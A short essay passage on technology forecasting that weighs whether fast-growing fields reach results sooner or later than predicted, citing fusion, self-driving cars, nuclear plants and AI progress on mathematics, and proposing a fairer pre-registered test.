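The fast-growing fields are split evenly between those whose forecasts were too late and those whose forecasts were too early, so fast growth alone does not indicate the direction of the error. The even split means little, because these are well-known cases and not a random sample. People remember forecasts that failed spectacularly and would take little notice of a fast-growing field whose forecasts were about right.

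The counterexamples rule out the simple claim that fast growth makes results arrive earlier than forecast. Unexpected growth may still bring results sooner than they would otherwise have come. Self-driving cars, for example, might have taken even longer with flat budgets. Fusion supports this weaker claim, since it received less funding than planners had assumed and progressed more slowly than predicted.

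Forecasters sometimes underestimate progress toward entirely new goals and overestimate it for technologies that already work. AI recently solved famous mathematical problems decades before most researchers expected, though no AI system had done so before. Nuclear plants already worked in the 1970s, but forecasters expected them to be much cheaper than they were. Limiting the simple claim to technologies that already work and are steadily improving, such as solar panels, therefore would not reliably separate underestimates from overestimates.

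In a fairer test, researchers would choose a list of technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out. For each one, they would record the predicted result, the predicted spending or production, and the existing trend. Of the cases in the table, only the fusion plan came with a full budget for each date, and Congress never funded the paths that would have tested it.
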